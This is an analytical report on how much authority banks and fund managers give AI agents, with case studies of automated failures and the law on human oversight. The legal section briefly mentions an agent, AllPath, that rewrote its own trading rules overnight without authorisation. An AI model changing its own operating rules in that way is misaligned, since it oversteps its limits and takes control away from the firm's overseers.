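Meta lets its fraud system decide routine cases alone, while OCBC sends every alert to an analyst. The best recent survey of which arrangement is more common is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), conducted with the FCA. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms took part and 105 of them answered the detailed questions about agents.

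| What the agents do | Firms with such agents |
|---|---|
| Support a human decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone, but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The most common agents help with office work and programming. No more than 9% of firms have, or expect to have within a year, agents that execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes. The shares overlap because a firm can have several kinds of agent. Two per cent of the 105 firms is only two firms.

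The question covered only agents, so the 2% does not measure the share of financial decisions that software makes alone. It excludes conventional scoring systems such as the online retailer's, which decided most payments without human review.

The 2% in the 2026 survey also can't be compared with the 2% in the 2024 survey, because the 2024 figures count uses of any kind of AI, while the 2026 figures count firms that have a certain kind of agent. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 118 firms reported that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. They also reported that 24% were semi-autonomous, but it is unclear from the Bank's wording whether this means 24% of all uses or 24% of the 55%, which would be about 13% of all uses. A bank with 50 AI systems, one of them fully autonomous, would have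 added one autonomous use out of 50 to the 2024 figure, but a bank with one broadly autonomous agent counts as a whole firm in the 2026 figure. The mix of respondents also changed, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out, and the results describe the firms that took part rather than the whole sector.

A count of firms also gives a small broker the same weight as a large bank. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the top ten respondents had 43% of the AI systems and 62% of those that firms rated most important. How much authority agents have in British finance therefore depends mostly on what a few large firms do.

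Other surveys give much higher figures. CIO Dive cites a report by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. That is about 58% of all firms, compared with 2% in Britain. But if "autonomy" includes acting within predefined rules, between 46% and 70% of the British firms would qualify, depending on how far the groups in the table overlap, so the two surveys may have found similar levels of autonomy.

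Whether an individual firm lets AI decide trades also depends on what counts as deciding. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article. Yet machine learning makes most of the decisions in one of Bridgewater's funds. Both can be true if the people who oversee that fund's trading can stop an order.

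### Asset managers' claims about AI

Two recent studies seem to disagree about how many asset managers have integrated AI. Mercer's *AI is boosting asset managers’ investment operations* (2026) reports that 55% of 131 asset managers surveyed in February 2026 said they had integrated AI into at least one investment process. Morningstar's *How Active Fund Managers Are Using Generative AI* examined about 3,200 investment strategies and found meaningful integration at fewer than 20 firms.

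Mercer relied on firms' own answers and counted even limited use of AI. A firm with 40 strategies would count if one of them used a language model to summarise company reports. Morningstar searched for strategies in which AI was a core part of the investment process, and found them mostly at firms such as BlackRock and AQR that have used statistical models for decades. It presumably missed some firms that use AI heavily but say little about it.

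Firms also have reasons to exaggerate their use of AI. Asset managers have little to gain by telling Mercer that they are behind on AI, because Mercer advises pension funds and other investors whose money they want. Morningstar says that managers have an incentive to market themselves as users of AI, that some present basic automation as AI, and that regulators have not clearly defined what counts. Nearly all of the more than 300 firms it has reviewed claim to use AI in some form. Managers say much less in formal documents, where a false claim could bring legal trouble. Morningstar cites the European securities regulator's finding that only about 145 of 44,000 funds sold under the EU's main rules for retail funds disclosed any use of AI.

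The studies agree much more closely on how much authority firms give AI. Only 5% of the firms in Mercer's survey (six or seven firms) gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. Mercer's *Moving Beyond the AI Pitch* reports that 6% use AI for decision-making, a difference that may be a single firm. Morningstar's interviews with portfolio managers and researchers between January and April 2026 suggest that most managers who pick shares by studying companies use a general-purpose tool for initial research and make the investment decisions themselves.

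### Managers who say AI has improved their results

Claims that AI improves managers' performance often rely on surveys in which managers judge their own results. In Mercer's survey, 69% of firms reported greater operational efficiency and 55% reported faster or better insights, but only 8% reported a measurable improvement in returns. Another 8% said AI had made their portfolios less volatile.

Even the 8% is hard to interpret. If AI had no effect, about half of the firms would still see better returns after adopting it than before, by luck. Only ten or eleven firms claimed an improvement, which suggests that most were careful about crediting AI. But Mercer did not compare the firms' returns with those of similar firms without AI, so we can't tell whether the firms that did credit AI were right to.

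Finance chiefs at ordinary companies are more positive. FM Magazine's *Are finance leaders moving too fast on agentic AI?* reports a survey by the software company Avalara of more than 1,500 chief financial officers and other senior finance leaders in the UK, the US, India and Australia. Some 38% said that agents had produced a return on investment "at scale", and 50% reported a limited return. However, Avalara surveyed only people with recent experience of agents, which would leave out companies that had given up on them some time ago. And 92% of respondents felt moderate or significant career pressure to show that agents were paying off, which makes them poor judges of whether their own projects have succeeded.

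Some researchers also correlate how much managers use AI with how highly they rate their own performance. The two can be correlated even if AI has no effect on performance. Suppose 200 fund managers answer a survey. Half work at well-run firms with good data, where 70% rate their performance highly whether or not they use AI. The other half work at weaker firms, where 30% do, again regardless of AI use. Well-run firms also buy new tools sooner, so 80 of their 100 managers use AI heavily, compared with 20 of the 100 at weaker firms. Then 62% of the heavy users rate their performance highly, compared with 38% of the other managers, entirely because of the difference in firm quality.

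A researcher could correct for this by comparing managers within each type of firm, but only if the survey recorded which firms were well run. Good performance may also lead to AI use, because a manager who has had a good year finds it easier to get money for AI. And an optimistic manager may overstate both her AI use and her performance. A larger sample would not fix any of these problems.

Self-ratings would be doubtful even if researchers assigned the tool at random, because people can become more confident without making better decisions, as the retailer's fraud analysts did. Surveys can show where managers think AI helps, but they can't replace a randomised test of actual results, such as the car lender's.

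### What managers now do

Few managers have handed over their decisions, but some of their work has changed. Don Cody of Global Macro Asset Management told The Daily Upside that a small firm can now do in an afternoon what once took a team of analysts. Magallanes, a Spanish fund manager, gave ChatGPT to the whole firm and told Morningstar this was like having several junior analysts available around the clock. In both cases the manager receives more research and has to judge how much of it to trust. Brookings' *Hybrid jobs* describes this as a shift from producing reports to validating AI-generated ones, but it is a commentary with no measurements of its own.

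Avalara asked finance leaders about seven processes, and the most common arrangement was for AI to make a recommendation that a person had to approve. In six of them, fewer than 15% of the leaders let AI act alone and brought in people only for exceptions. So the manager described in economic theory, who handles the exceptions, is still fairly rare, at least in corporate finance departments.

According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), some participants from banks and insurers at three roundtables in late 2025 said that agents made it harder to rely on a human in the loop. Several suggested putting more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system may do. If firms do this, managers may spend less time judging individual cases and more time deciding which cases the system is allowed to handle.

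Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, proposes basing that choice on how serious and reversible a decision is and how well someone can verify it independently. Software may act alone, within limits, only if mistakes are minor or easy to undo and the checks are strong. For example, a bank might let an agent hold a payment for half an hour but require a person to approve closing a customer's account. Sisodia has not tested the scheme, and strong verification will often be difficult because a bank can check whether a document exists much more easily than whether an explanation for a payment is true.

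Some staff have to answer for decisions they no longer make. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States for *From Tool to Agent*. Five worked at banks, and two of those were branch managers. At the banks, an automated system approved or refused loans, and staff had to explain its decisions to customers. Lee and colleagues call this an asymmetry between accountability and authority. They argue that these staff need reasons they can pass on and alternatives they can offer the customer. Five interviews can't show how common the problem is, but it would be easy to miss in a survey because a branch manager may still talk to every applicant and sign every letter after losing any say in who gets a loan.

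Responsibility can also be shared among too many people. In the 2024 Bank of England survey, 72% of firms that used or planned to use AI held executive leaders accountable for it, and most named at least three accountable people or bodies. This can help if each has a distinct job, as the portfolio manager and the risk manager do for a share purchase. But if they are all responsible for the same outcome, each may assume that another has checked.

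### Numbers of managers and junior staff

It is much harder to tell whether banks and funds now need fewer managers, because surveys of AI adoption mostly count firms and systems, not managers. Sisodia, who reviewed research published up to October 2026, treats the net effect on employment as an open question, because firms that get more output from each team can either shrink the team or give it more work, as OCBC did with its three fraud analysts.

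Span of control is also hard to measure when some of the workers are software. Suppose a head of fraud operations supervises ten analysts. The bank adds 20 agents, which she also supervises, and five analysts leave. A study that counts only people would report that her span fell from ten to five, while one that also counts agents, as Ide and Talamàs do in their model, would report that it rose to 25. Neither number measures whether she has enough time to find the agents' mistakes.

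The most relevant job data concern young workers. Sisodia describes a study by Stanford researchers who used payroll records to track employment in jobs where AI can do many of the tasks. After generative AI came into wide use, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell by 13% relative to other workers, while employment of older people in the same jobs was more stable. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19% but found no widespread displacement.

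These figures cover the whole economy, so they don't show that banks hired 19% fewer graduates. A relative decline may also come partly from growth in the comparison group. The result is still relevant to finance because junior analysts do a lot of the searching, summarising and drafting that language models do well. Sisodia cites research by Eisfeldt and Schubert (2025), who found that generative AI could affect productivity in finance jobs almost twice as much as in the average job. Jobs with more personal contact, such as financial advice and some management, were less exposed. Eisfeldt and Schubert also found that demand for AI skills in finance and insurance job advertisements roughly tripled between the release of ChatGPT and mid-2024, although advertisements don't show how many people employers hired.

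Announcements and forecasts are weaker evidence still. Brookings describes how Klarna, a Swedish payments company, laid off 700 people because of automation and later rehired for jobs that involved more oversight and judgement. Brookings doesn't say how many people Klarna rehired, so the net change is unclear. In a survey of 300 bank leaders in 31 countries, 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031, according to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026). FT Longitude conducted the survey with SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks. A forecast for 2031 is also not evidence that managers have already lost their jobs.

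### Who will supervise the agents in ten years

Bainbridge feared that the people who succeeded skilled operators would never acquire the same skills. Morningstar sees the same danger in asset management and calls it an "oversight trap", because AI is also increasing the amount of work that experienced people have to check. Sisodia adds that an AI assistant can improve a junior's output faster than it improves her ability.

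The damage would take years to appear. Suppose a bank needs two new senior fraud investigators a year, and one in five of its first-level analysts reaches that standard after eight years. The bank then has to hire ten analysts a year. If AI agents let it hire only five, it saves money immediately, but eight years later it starts getting one new investigator a year instead of two. It could hire the other from a rival, but not if all its rivals had cut hiring too. It could also avoid the shortage by training its recruits better, so that two in five reached the senior level.

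Some evidence suggests that AI can help beginners learn. Sisodia cites a field study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support workers, much more for novices than for experienced workers. The researchers think this was partly because the tool passed on the best workers' methods. A junior fraud analyst might learn in the same way from an agent that shows which accounts an expert would look at next.

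But the study can't settle the argument, because a worker who performs well with the assistant may have learned very little. Support staff also find out quickly whether they have solved a customer's problem, while a share analyst may wait years to find out whether a decision was right. To test the claim properly, a bank could train one group of recruits with AI and another without, then have both groups decide the same cases alone. The test should also include cases in which the AI's answer is wrong, because future supervisors will need to find those errors.

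The argument probably applies to some junior tasks more than others. Copying figures into a presentation teaches little about judging a company, but clearing hundreds of alerts teaches an analyst what ordinary customers do, if somebody tells her when she gets one wrong. According to Morningstar, the fund manager Ninety One is developing agents that shadow its human analysts, to find out where people add the most value. Comparing the agents with the analysts could show which tasks a machine now does as well as a person, but not which of those tasks made the analysts good at their jobs.

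### Speed before governance

If new supervisors take eight years to train, firms have a reason to plan before they automate, but many finance leaders feel pushed to automate first. In Avalara's survey, 29% said they focused entirely on speed and 41% mostly on speed, while 7% put governance first. In a KPMG survey from May and June 2026, American executives in banking, asset management, private equity and technology named pressure to show value to investors or boards as one of the main influences on their AI strategy.

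Avalara sponsored the survey, and its chief executive used the results to argue for agents with "governed workflows, and clear controls", so the exact figures deserve some caution. The respondents also work in corporate finance departments, not on trading desks or fraud teams. But the answers reveal a problem regardless of Avalara's interpretation. Some 97% of respondents were very or somewhat confident that they could fully explain an agent's actions to an auditor or regulator, yet 36% had nobody specifically responsible for understanding how the agents work. If everyone answered both questions, at least 33% were confident they could give this explanation even though nobody at their company had that responsibility.

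FT Longitude's survey found similar gaps at banks. Only 18% had AI governance fully in operation, and 42% had no defined way to switch off a model that crossed its limits. In the British survey, by contrast, 94% of firms that answered in full had company-wide policies, principles or standards for AI. The results may differ because some firms have policies they don't fully apply. Only about half of the British firms reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

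According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA found that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. When problems arose, staff had no clear way to report them or challenge the tools' decisions, and gaps in accountability remained even after the firms added controls.

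## Failures with and without a person in the decision

Official investigations of failures can reveal more than surveys of what firms say about their controls, because regulators can demand e-mails and system logs and work out, sometimes to the minute, what staff could see. The four cases in this section are two trading errors, a state's false accusations of benefit fraud, and a bank's missed reports of suspicious activity. None involved a language-model agent, but they are relevant because the people in them set limits, watched screens and reviewed alerts, as firms now expect the supervisors of agents to do.

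### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012 SMARS traded 397 million shares by mistake in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years.

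In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg used a counter to stop trading once it had traded as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it began to install new code on the eight SMARS servers that reused the switch that had once started Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the installation. When orders using the switch reached that server, they started Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it.

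Staff could have found the mistake before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them.

Senior staff then saw a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to customer orders. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. The monitoring screen issued no alerts, did not show the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

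Knight had people on the loop, and they quickly saw that something was wrong. They could not practically have approved each trade, because SMARS was making about 1,500 a second. An automatic limit could have worked. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, so at the average pace they would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

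The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. A second technician would have had time before the market opened and would have known what to look for, unlike the staff who had to diagnose the fault during trading. The SEC had the benefit of hindsight, and Knight settled without admitting or denying its findings. But Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data, and it fixed that system without asking whether others needed similar controls.

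An AI agent could cause the same kind of loss. The mistaken trades averaged only about 100 shares, so a limit on order size would probably not have stopped them. A separate checker like the one Gong and colleagues propose would also have to add up an agent's orders and compare the total with what the agent was supposed to trade.

### Citigroup, 2022

A trader at Citigroup both caused and stopped an error on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the order form's field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth thousands of dollars, so this created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the next 16 minutes.

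The trader checked the value, but in a field that multiplied the number of units by the price of the index. The price data was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected to see. Other fields showed the true total. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only 18 visible without scrolling. The warning about the total value of the basket omitted the amount, again because of the missing data. The trader overrode every warning the system allowed traders to override. A final box showed the total remaining after the automatic blocks, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

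| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks, which traders can't override, stopped it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept it | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system began to sell, then suspended it | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still available for sale when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the basket by value. A hard limit on the basket's total value would have stopped all of it, but the London desk had no such limit. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. In 2022 it was $4 billion, almost 70 times the size of the order the trader meant to place. Another control suspended an order if the share's price moved by 15%. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% when markets became volatile in March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

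The people responsible for monitoring the orders did not stop the sale. The usual team was on scheduled leave and had handed over its duties at 8:48, six minutes before the error. The desk that took over, which normally monitored orders from outside clients, received 284 alerts in six seconds and did not escalate them. As European shares fell, its staff called trading desks and checked newswires to find the cause, but did not at first connect the fall with an order from their own firm. A separate team's software had filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team e-mailed a warning at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

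The trader found the error at 9:07 by looking at a different risk screen. It should have shown a positive position of about $1.1 billion but showed a negative one of $800 million, which was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order, saw what had happened and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 9:10. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). Citigroup would probably have lost much more if the trader had not cancelled the order, because $24.6 billion of orders were still available for sale.

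The trader was formally a human in the loop, since nothing went to the market until they clicked. But they were approving their own mistake, and the figure they checked came from the same incorrect entry. The risk screen was more useful because the trader had a separate expectation of what it should show. A manager who approves an AI agent's orders might do better if she wrote down the position she expected before looking at the agent's figures, though one trader's experience on one morning cannot show how much this would help.

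### Michigan's automated fraud findings, 2013 to 2015

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud in benefit claims. MiDAS could carry out the whole procedure without human review. It compared a person's claim with employers' records and flagged any discrepancy. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, which heard a lawsuit about the system, the software then sent a questionnaire, used a logic tree to decide whether the claimant had committed fraud, and started to collect the money.

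Claimants had ten days to answer a multiple-choice questionnaire, according to another opinion in the lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*. Certain answers, or failure to return the questionnaire, automatically led to a finding of fraud. A person could therefore lose her benefits because the questionnaire was sent to an old address.

One common mistake came from averaging wages. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Her employer reported only the quarterly total, which averaged $500 a week, so she seemed to have been working while claiming benefits.

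The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the findings that claimants had not appealed. The final results are in the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
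| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automated cases, reported by the Associated Press (2017).

The final figures suggest that human involvement reduced errors, but they don't show by how much, because the agency did not run an experiment and the cases that went to investigators may have had stronger evidence from the start. Even with an investigator involved, nearly 10,000 findings were wrong, more than two in five.

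Cases handled by investigators often contained the same mistake as those the computer decided. The agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over the quarter. An investigator who accepts the averaging will reach the same conclusion as the software, however carefully she reads the file. Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency contacted claimants and learned something new. The online retailer's fraud analysts also considered asking the customer the step most likely to produce the right answer.

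Some claimants still owed money after a reversal. In most reversed cases, the agency's final review found that the person had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was therefore worse at judging intent than at finding overpayments. Intent is hard to establish from a mismatch between two records, and it greatly affected the penalty.

People found to have committed fraud could face a 400% penalty, the Associated Press reports, so someone accused of taking $3,000 might owe another $12,000. The state intercepted tax refunds and took money from wages. Claimants had 30 days to contest a finding, but many never received notice of it, according to the state auditor (Michigan Public, 2016). WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that the agency reversed about 44,000 findings in total and refunded $20.8 million. The refunds understate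 the harm because they do not compensate people for months without benefits or for being called fraudsters. Claimants later won a $20 million settlement after nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan (2024), which puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

The agency could have found the problem much sooner. Michigan Public reports that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, which should have prompted a wider check. But appeals settled only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, so an official who took the lack of an appeal as agreement would have thought the system was working well. With an error rate of 85%, rechecking a random sample of 20 automated findings would have turned up about 17 mistakes.

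### Bank of America, 2018 to 2025

Unlike the Michigan system, which accused too many people, Bank of America's monitoring system sent too few cases to investigators. On 13 October 2026, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) fined the bank $1.2 billion, and the bank admitted wilfully breaking the law on money laundering from 2018 to 2025. The International Business Times' *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* (2026) notes that a $750 million fine from the national bank regulator, the OCC, counts towards the $1.2 billion.

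The bank's software, Event Processor, gave points to alerts and added them up for each customer. It usually opened a case only when the total reached 20 points within 13 months. The bank had originally set this threshold by judgement and kept it until December 2023, according to a lawyers' summary of FinCEN's order, Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026). Some high-risk factors earned only one point, so a customer who triggered nothing else would have needed 20 such alerts before an investigator saw the case.

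The bank's own tests showed that the threshold was too high. Between 38% and 45% of the alert groups that scored just below 20 warranted a suspicious activity report. On average, investigators would have found one that the bank was legally required to report for every two or three groups they reviewed. By comparison, about one in twelve alerts at the invented bank in the first section was a fraud.

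Managers knew about these results but were trying to limit the number of investigations. In 2021 the bank lowered the points overall and described the aim as "case load reduction" with a "permissible" loss of reports. In 2023, after another test produced unwelcome results, the head of financial crimes told a senior manager to repeat it. The conclusion from the repeat was that the software was "working as intended".

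The bank finally lowered the threshold. It expected the new settings to add about 16,000 investigations a month, which would require 750 more employees, according to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026). That is about 21 extra cases a month for each new employee, or about one per working day. When the bank reviewed past activity using the lower threshold, it found nearly 8,900 suspicious activity reports it should have filed, covering almost $4 billion of transactions. Such a report is not proof of a crime, so some of the customers involved may have done nothing wrong.

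FinCEN found that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. If each employee had cost $100,000 a year, leaving the 750 jobs unfilled would have saved $75 million a year. A manager judged by her department's costs or backlog would have appeared to be doing well for years. The missing reports would not have counted against her because nobody had opened the cases.

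The software never showed investigators these cases, so automation bias cannot explain why they missed them. People still investigated the cases they received and decided whether to report them, so the bank could truthfully have said that it kept a human in the loop. But managers had decided in advance what investigators would see by choosing the threshold and the points, which the software applied consistently. *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) describes the software as a system of fixed rules and says it is unclear whether the bank used AI.

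Lowering the threshold could not solve the problem without more staff. Crowley and Priamursky report that 200,000 alerts had no assigned investigator in 2024, and that from 2019 to 2023 the bank never escalated 18% to 44% of the suspicious activity its system captured. *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026), also from their law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, describes that range as the share of potentially suspicious activity for which the bank filed no report. It attributes the missing reports to both a shortage of investigators and software that failed to open cases.

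Another fault began with human decisions. When an analyst cleared an alert as a false positive, the system automatically released later payments that matched it, so a single analyst's mistake could become a permanent rule. An AI agent that learns from analysts' past decisions could also repeat a mistake, and the resulting rule might be harder to find because nobody had written it down.

Even when compliance staff saw a problem, they could not always act on it. In 2022 they recommended closing the accounts of an online car auction business. It had been the subject of more than 100 money-laundering cases, and the bank could not establish where the business's money came from. The team managing the relationship objected, calling the business "a large and valued client", and the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk instead.

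Bank of America's brokerage arm, Merrill Lynch, used the same software and the same 20-point threshold. It paid $7.5 million in June 2026 to settle SEC charges that it had failed to file hundreds of reports over more than four years, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026). A bad threshold can therefore affect several businesses at once. Similarly, many agents that share a language model could make the same mistake.

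### Errors that nobody investigates

These four cases cannot show whether people or machines are better at preventing mistakes, because investigators write reports about failures but seldom about errors that people or machines stopped. Suppose traders at a bank make 1,000 serious typing errors over ten years. They notice 900 before sending the order, automatic limits stop another 99, and one reaches the market. The official report on that error would describe a trader who ignored the warnings and a limit that failed. A reader might conclude that traders' own checks are useless, although those checks caught 90% of the errors.

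The bias also favours the machine. When an agent wrongly closes a money-laundering alert, the mistake may never come to light, whereas a sudden trading loss is hard to miss. Michigan's errors became public partly because the people it accused could complain. Bank of America's missed reports had no obvious victim to draw attention to them, and the bank counted them only after changing the threshold.

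Regulators also choose which failures to pursue, and their documents concentrate on the controls that would have prevented those failures. A second technician might well have prevented Knight's loss, but another broker cannot infer from this case how many errors a second technician would catch in a year, or how much time the technician would spend checking installations that were already correct.

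Banks could collect some of the missing evidence by counting the orders that their hard limits block, the orders that traders cancel after a warning, and the warnings that traders override without any harm. Citigroup's New York desk had a limit on the total value of a basket for nine years before the London error. The number of mistaken orders it stopped in that time would be better evidence of the limit's usefulness than the one order that got through in London, which had no such limit.

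## What the law requires a person to decide

Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion even though it employed investigators to decide which cases to report. Under US law, the bank was responsible for reporting suspicious activity, even when its software settings kept cases from those investigators.

People use "human oversight" for three different legal duties:

- A person must approve a decision before it takes effect.
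- A person must be able to stop the system or reverse what it did.
- A person or firm must answer for the result.

A firm can meet one of these duties but fail another. The table shows the main rules for trading and fraud as of December 2026.

| Rule | Must a person approve each decision? | Must a person be able to step in? | Who answers for the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | No | Not expressly; systems must reject orders over the limits | The broker, whose chief executive certifies the controls |
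| EU algorithmic trading standards | No, but a person authorises each algorithm | Yes | The investment firm |
| Suspicious activity reports, US and EU | No | No | The bank |
| Suspicious activity reports, UK | Yes, once staff report a suspicion internally | No | The bank, its staff and its reporting officer |
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Sometimes, if the decision seriously affects an individual | Often, at the customer's request | The firm that decides |
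| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | No | Yes, for high-risk systems | The system's maker and the firm using it |

### Trading limits and the power to cancel

Brokers that send orders directly to US exchanges must follow the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). Their controls must reject duplicate orders, orders with an unreasonable size or price, and any order that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit. The credit and capital limits cap total exposure, which matters for failures like Knight Capital's that build up through many small trades.

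Under this rule, the broker must keep its financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control", review its controls at least once a year and have its chief executive certify them. The rule does not require anyone to approve individual orders. Because only the broker may control its limits, a fund's AI agent cannot raise them.

The European standards require more human involvement. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which Britain kept after leaving the EU, requires a person chosen by senior management to authorise each trading algorithm before the firm uses it or substantially updates it. The firm must also record who made each material change and who approved it. A European investment firm could not legally have let AllPath, the personal agent that rewrote its own trading rules overnight, make those changes without authorisation if they counted as substantial.

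While the algorithm trades, the firm's systems must block orders that exceed limits on price, value or volume. They must also disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions and keep it disabled until a designated employee restarts it. The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor trading in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds. The firm can submit a blocked order only if the risk team verifies it and a designated person authorises it.

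The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. This power is valuable, but it cannot reverse completed sales, such as those made before Citigroup's trader cancelled the mistaken basket.

A firm cannot avoid these standards by adding a person who approves the trades. In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, published a non-binding briefing on algorithmic trading. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading still counts as algorithmic if a computer sets any individual parameter of an order, with exceptions for routing and work after the trade. Software that only makes investment decisions gets some relief from testing if people then execute the orders by hand. The standards do not mention AI, but Macfarlanes, a law firm, notes that ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence in their annual self-assessments.

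### Who decides on a suspicious activity report

US regulations require a bank to file a report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect certain kinds of crime. The bank must appoint someone to run its compliance programme, but the regulations do not require that person or anyone else to approve each report. *Agentic AI* (2025), by the law firm Phelps Dunbar, still advises community banks to have a human approve reports that AI agents help to prepare, as a safeguard.

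An American bank could therefore let an agent close alerts and file reports, but it would still be responsible for the agent's mistakes. The words "reason to suspect" make this a serious risk. If the agent closed an alert despite having evidence of money laundering, the bank would struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect anything just because no employee had read the file.

British law comes closest to requiring a human decision. Under the Money Laundering Regulations 2017, most firms must appoint an individual as their nominated officer. When an employee reports a suspicion, the officer must consider it alongside the firm's other information and decide whether there are grounds for suspicion. The Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, for the officer or other staff in regulated firms to fail to report when they should.

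But the officer's duty to decide starts only when somebody makes an internal report. If software closes an alert before any employee sees it, the officer has nothing to consider. The bank must still have adequate monitoring, so it could be at fault even though nobody failed to make a required decision.

EU law also places the duty to report on the bank, and a designated compliance officer sends the report. A new EU money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, expressly allows automated decisions, including those made with AI. It requires "meaningful human intervention" when a bank decides whether to take on, refuse or keep a customer, but not when it decides whether to file a report. A bank could therefore let an agent decide to report a customer to the authorities, but a person would have to be involved in a decision to close her account.

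### Freezing an account without a human decision

Data protection law covers fraud decisions that money-laundering law leaves to the bank. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Freezing the account that receives someone's wages probably has such an effect, while declining a card in a restaurant probably doesn't.

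The right has three exceptions. A firm may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if the law authorises it, or if the customer has explicitly consented. The regulation's preamble gives fraud monitoring as an example of what the law may authorise. Where a firm relies on a contract or consent, the customer can still demand that a person intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.

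The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman whose loan application a bank then refused. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. Had the court accepted this argument, the woman might not have had the protection of Article 22 from either company, because SCHUFA made no lending decision and the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

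The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores to banks. A bank might not avoid the problem by having an analyst confirm the blocks. If the analyst follows the score in nearly every case, a court could conclude that the score had determined the outcome before she saw the case.

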